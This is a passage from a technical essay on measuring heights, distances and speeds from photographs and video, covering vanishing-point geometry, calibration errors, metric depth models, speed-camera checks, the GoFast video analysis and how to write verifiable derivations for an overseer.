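For example, a camera 1.5 m above the ground points 20° downwards with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a man stands 3 m away. His feet are 479 pixels below the horizon, the top of his head is 118 pixels above it, and the vertical vanishing point $v$ is 3,111 pixels below it. The formula for a level camera gives his height as 1.5 × 597 / 479 = 1.87 m. Multiplying by 3,111 / 3,229, the ratio of the distances from $v$ to the horizon and to the top of his head, gives the correct height of 1.80 m.

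If the claimant knows the height of a reference object instead of the camera's height, they calculate the right-hand side of the equation for both objects and divide one result by the other, which cancels $C$. The method then needs the horizon, the vertical vanishing point and one known height, but not the focal length, the camera's position or the angle of tilt. It assumes that straight lines look straight in the image, so the claimant has to correct any lens distortion first.

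Criminisi, Reid and Zisserman also worked out how errors in reading the image affect the measured height. The user draws an ellipse around the top point and another around the foot to show how precisely each can be located. The method moves both points to their most likely positions on a line through the vertical vanishing point. It then combines their uncertainty with that of the horizon, the vanishing point and the scale to approximate the standard deviation of the height. The researchers checked this approximation against simulations with random errors and real images with known measurements.

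In their forensic example, a cheap security camera filmed a man whose true height was 190 cm. After correcting the lens distortion, they calculated his height as 190.6 cm. With one reference height, the uncertainty was ±4.1 cm at three standard deviations, which covers about 99.7% of results if the errors are normally distributed. Adding a filing cabinet and a table as further references reduced the uncertainty to ±2.9 cm.

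This interval doesn't account for posture. In another of their photographs, a man 180 cm tall was leaning on his right foot, and the calculation gave 178.8 cm. A slouch or thick-soled shoes could change a suspect's apparent height by several centimetres without affecting the calculated uncertainty.

Scenes such as a beach or a lawn may have no parallel lines on the ground. Cao and Foroosh (2004), in *Metrology from Vertical Objects*, used two photographs of the same two upright objects, taken from different positions with the same camera settings. The ratio of the objects' heights must be the same in both photographs, and this condition determines the focal length. Using a person of known height as the reference, they estimated a stick's height at 100.75 cm; its measured height was 99.4 cm.

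### Distances along the ground

Rearranging $y = fC/Z$ gives the depth of any point on flat ground seen by a level camera:

$$Z = \frac{fC}{y}$$

The distance formula, unlike the height formula, requires the focal length in pixels. With $f = 1000$ pixels and a camera 1.5 m up, a point 100 pixels below the horizon is 1000 × 1.5 / 100 = 15 m away. A point 20 pixels below the horizon is 75 m away.

Errors in $y$ matter much more at long range. If $y$ could be off by 5 pixels in either direction, the first point is between 14.3 and 15.8 m away and the second is between 60 and 100 m away. For small errors, the error in depth is about $Z^2/(fC)$ times the error in pixels, so it quadruples when the distance doubles. An overseer can calculate these ranges without the picture if the derivation states $f$, $C$ and $y$.

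Calculating the distance between two objects also requires their sideways positions. A ground point $x$ pixels to the right of the image centre is $X = xC/y$ metres to the right of the camera. Suppose one bollard is straight ahead and 100 pixels below the horizon, and another is 60 pixels below the horizon and 120 pixels to the right. Their depths are 15 m and 25 m, and the second is 120 × 1.5 / 60 = 3 m to the right. The distance between them is $\sqrt{10^2 + 3^2} = 10.4$ m.

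Depth is measured along the viewing axis, so it is shorter than the straight-line distance to anything off to one side. A ground point at a depth of 15 m and 500 pixels to the right is 7.5 m to the side, which makes it 16.8 m away along the ground. A claim that something is "15 m away" should specify whether that is depth or straight-line distance.

Car makers have used this geometry for decades to warn drivers about the vehicle ahead. *Vision-based ACC with a single camera* (Stein, Mano and Shashua, 2003) analysed how accurately one camera can measure the distance to another vehicle and its rate of change. *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, lists the main sources of error as mistakes in locating the bottom edge of the vehicle ahead, mistakes in locating the horizon,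 and roads that aren't flat.

Their remedy relies on the other vehicle's width staying constant. The system measures the width repeatedly and combines the results into a steady estimate $W$ in metres. In each new frame, it measures the vehicle's width in pixels, $w$, and calculates the distance as $fW/w$. A bump that briefly tilts the camera moves the horizon but hardly affects $w$. However, if $W$ was calculated using the wrong camera height, averaging more frames will not remove the error.

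*Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (2020) describes a similar system for flat roads that finds the horizon from the lane boundaries. According to the paper, the system outperforms trained networks and radar data under these conditions.

For a tilted camera, the simple formula is again slightly off. It puts the man in the tilted-camera example at 1000 × 1.5 / 479 = 3.1 m, although he is 3 m away. A ground-plane homography avoids this by converting the image position $(u, v)$ of a ground point directly to ground coordinates in metres:

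$$X = \frac{h_1 u + h_2 v + h_3}{h_7 u + h_8 v + h_9}, \qquad Y = \frac{h_4 u + h_5 v + h_6}{h_7 u + h_8 v + h_9}$$

Multiplying all nine numbers by the same factor doesn't change the conversion, so only eight are independent. Each ground point with known coordinates gives two equations, so four points are enough to determine the conversion, provided no three are in a line. The corners of a parking bay would work if someone has measured the bay. Criminisi, Reid and Zisserman used four known points to set the scale of the ground in a three-dimensional reconstruction of a building.

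This method does not need separate values for the focal length, camera height or tilt, because the four points account for them. The conversion is valid only on the ground, so applying it to the roof of a car gives a position well behind the car. It is also less reliable far outside the area between the known points, where small errors in their pixel positions have a large effect.

### Where the calibration comes from

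Calibration means finding the camera's focal length, lens distortion and orientation. A claimant can get these values in several ways.

| Source | What it can supply | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File metadata | Focal length | Someone has cropped, enlarged or resized the picture |
| A known, fixed camera | Focal length, distortion, height and tilt | Someone has moved the camera or changed its zoom |
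| Vanishing points | Horizon, tilt and focal length | The scene has few parallel lines, or cropping has moved the image centre |
| Motion sensor | Direction of gravity, and so the tilt | The ground slopes, or the sensor is inaccurate |
| Learned calibration | Estimates of focal length, distortion and tilt | The scene has few visual cues, or the crop is off-centre |

Photo files often record the focal length as a 35 mm equivalent, scaled to a film frame with a 43.3 mm diagonal. An uncropped picture of 4000 × 3000 pixels has a diagonal of 5000 pixels, so an equivalent of 26 mm is 26 × 5000 / 43.3, or about 3,000 pixels. This number applies only at that image size, and software often shrinks pictures before a VLM processes them. At a quarter of the width, the focal length is about 750 pixels. A claimant who reads positions in the small version but uses $f = 3000$ will make every ground distance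 four times too long.

Vanishing points can supply the focal length if they belong to two perpendicular directions, such as two walls that meet at a right angle. In the equation that Cao and Foroosh use, $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$ are the two vanishing points and $\mathbf{c}$ is the point where the viewing axis meets the image:

$$(\mathbf{v}_1 - \mathbf{c}) \cdot (\mathbf{v}_2 - \mathbf{c}) + f^2 = 0$$

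If the camera is level and the vanishing points are 800 pixels to the left and 1,250 pixels to the right of $\mathbf{c}$, the focal length is $\sqrt{800 \times 1250} = 1000$ pixels. Claimants usually take $\mathbf{c}$ to be the middle of the picture. If someone has cropped 400 pixels from the right-hand side, the middle moves 200 pixels to the left. The two distances become 600 and 1,450 pixels, and the calculated focal length falls to 933 pixels, which makes ground distances 7% too short.

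Cropping can cause larger errors when the claimant assumes the camera was level and places the horizon halfway up the picture. Cutting 60 pixels off the top makes this assumed horizon 30 pixels too low. A point 100 pixels below the real horizon is then only 70 pixels below the assumed one, and its calculated distance rises from 15 m to 21 m. A horizon constructed from road edges in the same cropped picture would still be correct.

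Enlarging a crop also increases the focal length in pixels, as in the zoom experiment by Noor and Arifin. This doesn't affect a height calculated from the horizon and a reference object, because that calculation doesn't use the focal length.

Lens distortion bends straight lines, especially near the edges of wide-angle pictures. In a common model, a point at distance $r$ from the centre, measured in focal lengths, moves to distance $r(1 + k_1 r^2)$. With $k_1 = -0.1$ and $f = 1000$ pixels, a point 800 pixels from the centre moves inwards by 51 pixels. If that point were the foot of an object, the error would be about ten times the 5-pixel error considered earlier. Fitting lines to the bent edges of a road also gives the wrong vanishing point.

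Sloping ground causes errors when the horizon comes from a motion sensor, because the sensor finds the horizon for level ground. Suppose the road rises by 2 m per 100 m, starting at the camera, with the same focal length of 1000 pixels. Every point on the road then appears 20 pixels higher than it would on level ground. A car 37.5 m away is 20 pixels below the horizon instead of 40, so the formula gives 75 m. The road's edges would give the vanishing line of the road itself, which is also 20 pixels higher, so the formula would give the correct distance. If the slope begins partway between the camera and the car, neither line is right for the whole road.

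Learned calibration uses a trained network to infer the camera's settings from the picture. The network in *CalibAnyView* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the upward direction and the angle above or below the horizon at each pixel. An optimisation step then finds the focal length, distortion and tilt that best fit these predictions. Like many learned methods, CalibAnyView assumes that the viewing axis passes through the middle of the image. The network can combine several frames from one camera, which improves its accuracy. A single picture with few cues is harder because different camera settings can produce nearly the same image.

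*Thinking with Camera* (2025) reports that sideways tilt is relatively easy to learn from edges and vanishing lines, whereas up-and-down tilt and field of view depend more on context. The ground-distance formula is sensitive to these last two. With $f = 1000$, an error of 1° in up-and-down tilt moves the horizon by about 17 pixels, so the estimated distance to a point at 15 m could be anywhere from 12.8 to 18.1 m.

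Some calibration methods indicate how reliable their estimates are. *GravCal* (2026) describes a model that uses the image to correct a motion sensor's gravity reading and returns a confidence score for each image. The score could help an overseer, but it comes from the same network, so it needs testing against known cases.

### Metric depth models as a different kind of source

A metric depth model needs no horizon or reference object from the user, because it learned to predict depth by training on pictures with measured depths.

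Models obtain the scale in different ways. Depth Pro estimates depth as if a standard camera had taken the picture, then adjusts the result in proportion to the actual focal length. If the user doesn't supply the focal length, another part of the network estimates it. UniDepthV2 and UniK3D estimate the viewing direction of each pixel and use it to predict depth.

*MoGe-2* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates shape from scale. One part of the network predicts a three-dimensional map of the scene without units, and another predicts a single number that converts the map to metres. In tests with a smaller version, the average depth error was 16.5% when the scale came from a summary of the whole image and 17.7% when it came from a part of the network that works mainly with local features. The scale therefore seems to depend on the scene as a whole, and there may be no particular object that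 a claimant could name as its source.

Two successors appeared in July 2026. *MoGe-3* (2026) adds a refinement step for fine detail. *FoundationGeo* (2026) predicts corrections that vary across the image and reports the best average accuracy of the models it compares. It also reports that some competitors are much less accurate on particular kinds of scene.

The comparison by Jiang and colleagues includes six models whose published training data contain none of the seven test datasets. The table gives their average depth error, as a percentage of the true depth, and the share of images that failed. As before, an image failed if fewer than half its pixels had an estimated depth within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

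| Model | Average error, camera unknown | Failed images | Average error, true camera settings given | Failed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Pro | 27.6% | 44.0% | 22.4% | 31.4% |
| UniDepthV2 | 21.3% | 21.6% | 18.5% | 14.4% |
| UniK3D | 16.1% | 15.0% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| MoGe-2 | 15.7% | 20.5% | 13.6% | 8.1% |
| MoGe-3 | 15.7% | 23.8% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| FoundationGeo | 13.5% | 15.4% | 13.8% | 9.7% |

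An average error of 13.5% would be about 2 m for a wall 15 m away. That may be good enough for many purposes, but when the camera is unknown, even FoundationGeo fails on about one image in seven. MoGe-3 is no more accurate than MoGe-2 in that situation, which is unsurprising if it mainly improves fine detail. All six models fail less often when given the true camera settings, so an overseer should ask whether the claimant supplied them.

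The errors can be large in ordinary scenes. Jiang and colleagues found ten images of empty tables on which all 11 architectures in their study failed, and MoGe-2 overestimated the depth in them by a factor of 1.6 to 4. On the flat printed patterns mentioned earlier, the estimated depths were typically too short by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. The same camera recorded an office with desks, chairs and a teddy bear, where the models estimated depth to within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for 84% to 96% of pixels.

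A second depth model is a weak check on such errors, because the errors may depend more on the scene than on the model. In eight recordings of plain or printed boards, differences between the recordings accounted for 84% of the variation in the models' average scale errors, while differences between the models accounted for 7%.

An overseer can recalculate a ground distance of 15 m from the focal length, camera height and pixel position used to derive it. A depth model's calculation is spread over millions of learned weights, and nobody can identify the fact that ties its result to metres. The overseer should therefore treat the model's estimate of 15 m at a pixel as an instrument reading, and check how accurate the model is on similar scenes and whether the reading agrees with something known about this scene.

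One known length in the picture can provide that check. Suppose a depth model puts a wall 15 m away, but its three-dimensional map makes a door in that wall only 1.6 m high. If the door is really 2.03 m high, the map is too small by a factor of 1.27, and the wall is about 19 m away. The corrected distance relies on the depth model only for the shape of the scene. Its scale comes from the door, which an overseer can assess like any other reference object.

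This correction works if the shape is right, as it was in most of the failures that Jiang and colleagues examined. But on DDAD, a dataset of driving scenes, 48% of the failures also had a distorted shape. A second known length at a different depth can reveal the distortion. If the door requires a factor of 1.27 but a car of known length near the camera requires 0.9, no single factor will correct the map.

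## Speed and acceleration from video

The methods so far measure a scene at a single moment. Measuring speed also requires the time between two moments, which is usually calculated from the video's frame rate, the number of pictures per second.

Suppose a fixed camera films a car driving across its view. The claimant can calculate the car's speed in four steps:

1. Track a point. The hub of the front wheel is in column 400 in frame 100 and column 700 in frame 118, so it moves 300 pixels in 18 frames.
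2. Convert pixels to metres. The car's wheelbase, the distance between its front and rear axles, is 2.70 m and spans 90 pixels. The scale factor is 2.70 / 90 = 0.03 m per pixel, so the car moves 300 × 0.03 = 9 m.
3. Convert frames to seconds. At 30 frames per second, 18 frames last 18 / 30 = 0.6 s.
4. Divide. The speed is 9 / 0.6 = 15 m/s, or 54 km/h.

The wheelbase is a good reference because manufacturers publish it and it is nearly the same distance from the camera as the wheel hub. If the car drives at a slight angle to the image, its path and its wheelbase look shorter by about the same factor, so most of the error cancels. The claimant should measure the wheelbase in both frames. If it grows from 90 to 100 pixels, the car has come closer and a single scale factor no longer works for both frames.

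The result is an average over 0.6 s, and it depends on tracking the same point throughout. A claimant who read the rear hub in the second frame would get 210 pixels and 38 km/h. Miscounting frames has a smaller effect. Frames 100 to 118 are 19 pictures but only 18 intervals, and using 19 would give 51 km/h.

The frame rate matters as much as the scale factor. If the camera actually recorded 25 frames per second, the car took 18 / 25 = 0.72 s and was travelling at 12.5 m/s, or 45 km/h. In a 50 km/h zone, the frame rate therefore determines whether the driver was speeding, even though every pixel reading stays the same.

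### Why acceleration is harder to measure

Li and colleagues, whose benchmark of questions about videos appeared earlier, give the standard formulas for calculating velocity and acceleration from positions at equal time intervals. These are called finite differences:

$$v \approx \frac{x_{t+\Delta t} - x_t}{\Delta t}, \qquad a \approx \frac{x_{t+2\Delta t} - 2x_{t+\Delta t} + x_t}{\Delta t^2}$$

Here $x_t$ is the position at time $t$ and $\Delta t$ is the interval. The second formula subtracts one velocity from the next and divides by $\Delta t$ again.

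Suppose the wheel hub is in column 560 in frame 109, halfway through the car's 18 frames. The car covers 160 pixels (4.8 m) in the first 0.3 s and 140 pixels (4.2 m) in the next 0.3 s, so its speed falls from 16 to 14 m/s. The acceleration is (14 − 16) / 0.3 = −6.7 m/s², which is hard braking. If the correct reading for frame 109 is column 557, the acceleration is only −4.7 m/s². The average speed over the 18 frames is 15 m/s either way.

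If each position can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the velocity can be wrong by up to $2\varepsilon/\Delta t$ and the acceleration by up to $4\varepsilon/\Delta t^2$. One pixel is 0.03 m here. With readings 0.3 s apart, a one-pixel error in each can change the velocity by up to 0.2 m/s and the acceleration by up to 1.3 m/s². With readings from consecutive frames, the errors can reach 1.8 m/s and 108 m/s². That acceleration error is eleven times the acceleration of gravity, so consecutive frames are useless for measuring how hard a car brakes.

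Using longer intervals or fitting a smooth curve to the positions in many frames reduces these errors. Both methods assume that the acceleration stayed roughly constant over that time. Neither corrects a wrong frame rate, which changes the calculated speed by the same factor as the frame rate and the acceleration by the square of that factor. At 25 frames per second, the braking of 6.7 m/s² becomes 4.6 m/s².

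### Frame timing and file metadata

The frame rate in a file's properties may differ from the rate the camera recorded at. Many phones record at a variable rate and take fewer pictures per second in dim light. Recorders drop frames when their storage or network connection can't keep up. Editing programs and video sites often re-encode a video (decode it and save it again), sometimes changing the frame rate by repeating, removing or blending frames.

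The table shows how such changes affect the car, for which the claimant counted 18 frames and assumed 30 per second.

| What happened | True speed when the claim is 54 km/h | What the file's metadata can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The camera recorded 25 frames per second | 45 km/h | The correct rate, if the file is the original |
| The camera slowed to 24 frames per second while the car passed | 43 km/h | Longer gaps between the frames' timestamps |
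| The recorder dropped 3 frames while the car passed | 46 km/h | A jump in the timestamps, if the recorder set them from its clock |
| Software repeated frames to turn 25 per second into 30 | 54 km/h, but a speed read from only a few frames could be wrong | Often nothing, because the new timestamps are evenly spaced |

Most video files store a timestamp for each frame, the time at which the player should show it. Free programs such as ffprobe can list these timestamps, so an overseer can get them without seeing the video. If frame 100 has the timestamp 4.00 s and frame 118 has 4.72 s, the interval is 0.72 s, whatever the nominal frame rate. Without the timestamps, the overseer can divide the total number of frames by the video's duration to get the average frame rate. The overseer can use the average to detect a wrong frame rate assumed for the whole file, but not a brief slowdown.

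Timestamps in a slow-motion video can be consistent and still give the wrong speed. A phone may record 240 frames per second and save a version that plays at 30. The car then takes 144 frames to move 300 pixels, and those frames span 4.8 s according to the timestamps. The claimant gets 6.75 km/h, an eighth of the true speed. Some phones store the original capture rate in a separate field, but exporting or uploading the video often removes it. The name of an editing program in the metadata, or a missing camera model, suggests that someone has re-encoded the file but can't be used to recover the original timing.

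Repeated frames leave a trace in the pixel readings. Suppose a car doing 54 km/h moves 20 pixels per frame in a video shot at 25 frames per second. If the video is converted to 30 frames per second by repeating frames, the car's successive steps are 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 and 0 pixels. An overseer can spot this pattern if the derivation lists the car's position in every frame, but not if it lists only the two end points. Blended frames are harder to detect because they smooth the steps.

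The overseer should also find out which frames the claimant received. Software often passes only a sample of a video to a VLM, such as one or two frames per second. A model that gets two frames per second from a 30-frame-per-second video sees every fifteenth frame. It can't have read positions in both frame 100 and frame 118 unless it extracted those frames with another tool.

### Gravity or a known speed as the anchor

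Some videos contain no object of known size but do show something fall. Ignoring air resistance, an object released from rest falls a distance of

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$$

where $g$ is 9.81 m/s² near the Earth's surface. In 0.4 s, it falls ½ × 9.81 × 0.4² = 0.785 m. If it falls 157 pixels in that time, the scale factor is 0.785 / 157 = 0.005 m per pixel. A box 80 pixels wide at the same depth is then 40 cm wide. This assumes that the camera is roughly level, since a strongly tilted one would foreshorten the fall.

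Anyone can look up $g$, so the anchor itself is very reliable. The method can still fail in several ways.

The claimant may not have seen the release. Suppose a hand hides the object for the first 0.1 s of its fall. It is already moving when it appears, so it falls 235 pixels in the next 0.4 s. Treating its first appearance as the release gives 0.785 / 235 = 0.0033 m per pixel, which is a third too small. Using three positions avoids this error because the acceleration formula doesn't depend on the starting speed. The object falls 78 pixels in the first 0.2 s after it appears and 157 in the next 0.2 s. The difference of 79 pixels corresponds to $g\Delta t^2$ = 9.81 × 0.2² = 0.39 m, which again gives about 0.005 m per pixel. But small reading errors matter more with the acceleration formula.

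Air resistance slows light objects. A table-tennis ball falls roughly 3% less than the formula predicts in 0.4 s and about 16% less in a full second, so the calculated scale factor is too large by slightly more than those percentages. The formula is useless for a feather or a balloon. A steel ball causes no noticeable error over the same short drop.

A wrong playback speed causes the largest error because the calculated distance depends on the square of the time. If the fall appears in eightfold slow motion, it seems to last 3.2 s. The formula then gives a distance of 50 m and a scale factor of 0.32 m per pixel, which is 64 times too large. This sensitivity makes a wrong speed easier to detect when the picture also contains a reference object. If a door gives a scale factor of 0.005 m per pixel, a fall of 157 pixels from rest must have taken 0.4 s. If that fall takes up 96 frames, the camera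 recorded 240 frames per second, even if the file's metadata give a different rate.

A pendulum's length can be calculated from its period, without any pixel readings. For small swings, a pendulum of length $L$ takes $T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$ to swing back and forth, so a period of 2 s means a length of 0.99 m. The system of He and colleagues, which reconstructs a filmed scene to measure it, fits physical laws like this one to the whole recorded motion.

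A known speed can replace a known size too. Suppose the log of a passing tram gives its speed as 36 km/h (10 m/s), and the tram moves 200 pixels in the 18 frames in which the car moves 300. If both are at the same depth, the car is travelling at 36 × 300 / 200 = 54 km/h. The frame rate doesn't affect this result, but it matters if the claimant uses the tram to measure a length. At 30 frames per second, the tram covers 6 m in 0.6 s and the scale factor is 0.03 m per pixel, but at 25 frames per second it is 0.036. The method also requires the tram's speed at that moment, so an average from the timetable isn't enough.

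### Motion towards the camera

A car driving straight at the camera hardly moves sideways in the image, so tracking a point and applying one scale factor would give a speed close to zero. The speed can instead be calculated from how the car's width in the image grows. As in the driver-assistance system described earlier, the car's distance is $fW/w$, where $W$ is its real width and $w$ its width in pixels.

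With $f = 1000$ pixels, a car 1.8 m wide that appears 60 pixels wide is 30 m away. If it appears 90 pixels wide 20 frames later, it is 20 m away. It has covered 10 m in 0.67 s, so its speed is 54 km/h. Errors of one pixel in the two widths could put the calculated speed anywhere from 50 to 58 km/h. For the car crossing the view, the same errors in the wheel hub's position would change the result by less than 1%.

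The time until the car reaches the camera requires neither the focal length nor the car's width. If the speed stays constant, the time remaining after the second reading is

$$\frac{\Delta t}{w_2/w_1 - 1}$$

which is 0.67 / (90/60 − 1) = 1.3 s. Twice the width at twice the distance and twice the speed would look the same and take just as long to arrive.

If a car on flat ground moves partly across the camera's view, the claimant can use the horizon or a ground-plane homography to calculate the ground coordinates of one tyre's contact point in two frames. The speed is the distance between the two positions divided by the time between the frames.

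### The second check in speed cameras

Marks painted on the road can replace a homography, with no calculation needed. The Gatso Type 24+AUS, a Dutch-made speed camera used in Britain, measures a car's speed by radar and takes two photographs a known time apart. Distant marks look closer together in the photographs, but this doesn't matter because a person only has to count the marks the car has passed.

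For example, suppose the marks are 5 feet apart and the photographs are taken 0.5 s apart. If the rear tyres advance by six spaces, the car has covered 30 feet, so its speed is 60 feet per second, or 41 mph. This supports a radar reading of 40 mph. If the tyres advance by only five spaces, the calculated speed is 34 mph, which is 15% below the radar reading.

The Home Office's *Speedmeter, traffic light and prohibited lane enforcement camera handbook* (2022) requires automatic speed cameras in Great Britain to have such a second method. If its result isn't within 10% of the main measurement, the authorities must reject the offence. One 5-foot space in 0.5 s is 6.8 mph, or 17% of 40 mph, so with these numbers the person checking the photographs has to estimate fractions of a space.

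According to the Home Office's *Gatsometer Type 24+AUS and photogrammetry* (2011), a reply to a freedom of information request, the department first approved this camera with photogrammetry, the calculation of real positions from photographs. It later also accepted the painted marks, a simplification of that method, because they took less work and courts found them easier to understand.

Another such reply, the Home Office's *GATSO Type 24+AUS speed device* (2011), explains that marks at any known spacing can be used. It also describes a fault that the second check can catch. Very rarely, and only when the camera reported speeds under 30 mph, the two results differed by far more than 10%. The department therefore didn't allow the camera to enforce speeds below 30 mph, although the mismatch would have invalidated a prosecution anyway.

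The check is only useful if the two methods don't share an error. Radar calculates speed from the change in frequency of a reflected wave, while the photographic method uses distance and time. The Home Office asks that the second method use a different principle wherever possible, and that the two methods be electrically and physically isolated from each other. Before approval, an independent laboratory has to compare the second method with an accurate reference on at least 500 vehicle passages. Nobody may use the main measurement to filter or correct the second method's results during these tests.

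Average-speed cameras calculate speed by dividing the distance between two points on the road by the travel time. The second check may not be able to use a different principle. If it also uses two timed images, it must run on a different type of clock, because a fault in a shared clock would make both speeds wrong by the same factor and they would still agree.

For cameras that take pairs of photographs, the handbook requires testers to measure at least 100 intervals, all within 1% of the stated time. Video checks must use an interval of more than 0.5 s, which means at least 13 frames of 40 milliseconds each. An error of one frame in 13 is nearly 8%, so over a much shorter interval the same error could use up the whole 10% tolerance. At 25 frames per second, the camera must display an error message in the image whenever the time between frames is off by more than 1%. The rules also forbid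 interpolated frames when a digital video is the record of the offence.

Records from automatic average-speed cameras must include the distance and elapsed time, to the full precision used in the calculation. A reader who sees 1,000 m and 40.0 s can confirm a speed of 25 m/s (56 mph) without the photographs. For networks of these cameras, engineers measure the shortest route a vehicle could take, normally three times, and use the smallest result. A driver who takes a longer line through a bend therefore travels slightly faster than the record shows.

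Someone who has only the written record of a Gatso check can recalculate the speed from the marks and compare it with the radar reading. They still have to trust that the marks are spaced as stated, that they were counted correctly, and that the car in the photographs is the one the radar measured.

### Moving cameras

When the camera moves, stationary objects move across the image too, so the claimant has to remove this motion from the measurement. If the camera only turns, distant and nearby objects shift by about the same amount near the middle of the picture. The claimant can then subtract the shift of any stationary object.

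If the camera travels sideways, nearby objects shift more than distant ones, an effect called parallax. Suppose someone films the car from a vehicle going in the same direction. The car is 30 m away and moves 300 pixels to the right in 0.6 s, while a lamp post beside it moves 100 pixels to the left. Relative to the ground, the car has moved 400 pixels. At 0.03 m per pixel, that is 12 m in 0.6 s, so its speed is 72 km/h.

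A tree 60 m away shifts by only 50 pixels. Correcting with the tree instead of the lamp post would give 350 pixels and 63 km/h. The stationary object therefore has to be at the same depth as the moving one, or the claimant has to know both depths. Image stabilisation in phones also complicates this because it shifts and crops each frame to hide the camera's movement.

### The GoFast calculation

In January 2015, a US Navy F/A-18F jet off Florida recorded an infrared video known as GoFast. The camera follows a small object that seems to move fast just above the sea. Nothing stationary is visible at the same distance from the camera as the object, but the display shows the camera's angles, the distance to the object, and the jet's altitude and speed.

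NASA's *UAP Independent Study Team Final Report* (2023), on "unidentified anomalous phenomena", uses these numbers to estimate that the object was at an altitude of about 13,000 feet, 4.2 miles from the ocean behind it along the line of sight. It also calculates that the object moved about 390 m in 22 s, an average of 40 mph. The report acknowledges that this calculation neglects the effect of wind on the jet.

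A fuller derivation is in AARO's *Case* (2025), a report by the US Defense Department's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office. It compares two moments 13 s apart:

| Display reading | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Camera angle to the left | 49° | 57° |
| Camera angle downwards | 29° | 35° |
| Distance to the object | 4.0 nautical miles (7,408 m) | 3.4 nautical miles (6,297 m) |
| Jet's altitude | 25,000 ft | 25,010 ft |
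| Jet's speed | Mach 0.61 | Mach 0.62 |

The first step is to find the object's starting position. It is 7,408 × sin 29° = 3,591 m below the jet, at an altitude of 4,029 m, or about 13,200 feet. Its horizontal distance from the jet is 7,408 × cos 29° = 6,479 m. Given the camera's angle to the left, this places the object 4,251 m ahead of the jet and 4,890 m to its left.

Next comes the jet's own motion. It travels at about 190 m/s and banks at 14° to the left, so it flies in a curve with a radius of

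$$R = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta} = \frac{190^2}{9.81 \times \tan 14^\circ} \approx 14{,}760 \text{ m}$$

In 13 s, it covers 2,470 m and turns 9.6°. It ends 2,461 m ahead of its starting point and 207 m to the left.

Repeating the first step with the final readings, and allowing for the turn, puts the object 2,049 m ahead of the jet's new position and 4,734 m to the left. Measured from the jet's starting point, that is 4,510 m ahead and 4,941 m to the left. So the object moved 259 m forwards, 51 m to the left and 21 m vertically, a straight-line distance of 265 m. Dividing by 13 s gives a speed of about 20 m/s, or 45 mph.

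Extending the camera's line of sight to the sea, using the same numbers, shows that the point behind the object moved about 2.2 km in those 13 s, or roughly 170 m/s. Viewers who assume that the object is just above the water mistake this for the object's speed, which is why it looks so fast.

The 265 m is a small difference between positions several kilometres from the jet, so rounding has a large effect. The display gives the object's distance from the jet to the nearest 0.1 nautical mile, so each reading could be off by about 93 m. To reduce this error, AARO noted the frames in which a displayed number changed and fitted smooth curves through those points. This lowered the object's estimated movement to 226 m and its estimated speed to 17.4 m/s (39 mph).

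That is close to NASA's 40 mph, but both figures leave out the wind. The jet's Mach number gives its speed through the air, which was itself moving. According to weather records, the wind at the jet's altitude was 52 m/s, enough to carry the jet 676 m in 13 s. The display doesn't include the jet's compass heading, so AARO repeated the calculation for every possible wind direction relative to the jet. It found that the object's speed over the ground was between about 32 and 72 m/s (72 to 161 mph). The earlier estimates of about 40 mph are below this range, and their agreement was not evidence that they were right, because both left out the wind.

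The wind at the object's altitude was 30.9 m/s. After subtracting it, the report gives the object's speed through the air as 2 to 41 m/s (5 to 92 mph) and concludes with high confidence that it wasn't anomalous, but says the exact speeds shouldn't be taken literally. The object's altitude is more certain because it depends only on the jet's altitude, the downward camera angle and the distance to the object.

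The speed calculation still assumes that the displayed distance is correct, the jet's speed and bank are nearly constant, and the historical wind data match the conditions at that place and time. Analysts had to work from a compressed public copy of the video because the original file and its metadata no longer exist.

A reader can check much of this without the video. NASA gives the jet's speed as 435 mph and its bank as 15°, and from these derives a turning radius of about 16 km. The formula above gives 14.4 km, which changes the jet's sideways position after 22 s by about 60 m. The other report once gives the final distance as 6,279 m, but this is only a typing error, since 3.4 nautical miles is 6,297 m and the later calculation uses that number.

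## Writing the derivation for a reader without the image

Readers can recalculate the speed of the GoFast object without the video because AARO printed the display readings, the time between them and each step of the calculation. A claimant can write the same kind of record for an ordinary photograph. This one supports the claim that the sign is 65 cm wide:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Width of the sign in centimetres, from the left edge to the right edge of the plate, along the wall |
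| Picture | One photograph of 1920 × 1080 pixels, not cropped or resized. Positions are (column, row), counted from the top left |
| Readings of the sign | Left edge (410, 322), right edge (540, 322): 130 pixels |
| Readings of the door | Left edge (700, 560), right edge (880, 560): 180 pixels. Top (790, 350), bottom (790, 756): 406 pixels |
| Anchor | The door is 90 cm wide and 203 cm high, according to the architect's list of doors |
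| Assumptions | The sign and the door lie flat on the same wall, the wall faces the camera, and lens distortion is negligible |
| Formula | 130 × 90 / 180 = 65 cm |
| Error | Each edge ±1 pixel, door ±1 cm. In the worst case, the width is between 62.6 and 67.5 cm |

The readings include coordinates because nobody can tell from "130 pixels" which two points the claimant compared. Someone who later gets the image can go to column 410, row 322 and see whether the sign's edge is there. In a video, each reading also needs the frame's number and timestamp.

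The formula doesn't use the door's height, but the height helps test the assumption that the wall faces the camera. The real door's ratio of width to height is 90 / 203 = 0.44, and the ratio in the image is the same, 180 / 406 = 0.44. If the wall were turned 30° from facing the camera, the door would be only about 156 pixels wide in the image and the ratio would be 0.38. Including an extra measurement like this takes the claimant almost no extra work.

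The anchor needs a source because a door width of 90 cm taken from the architect's list deserves a different margin of error than an assumption that doors are usually about 90 cm wide. The record should also list any facts the claimant received but did not use, because otherwise the claimant could drop an inconvenient fact without leaving a trace. SceneRuler, He and colleagues' system for reconstructing a filmed scene, has to link each stated fact to a quantity in the scene or a measurement in the image, or else record that nothing visible corresponds to it and give a reason.

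If the anchor is a row of equal marks, such as the divisions on a ruler, SceneRuler picks two marks as far apart as it can reliably count, and records their positions and the number of spaces between them. Over ten spaces, an error of one pixel changes the calculated length of each space by only a tenth of a pixel.

### Defining the quantity

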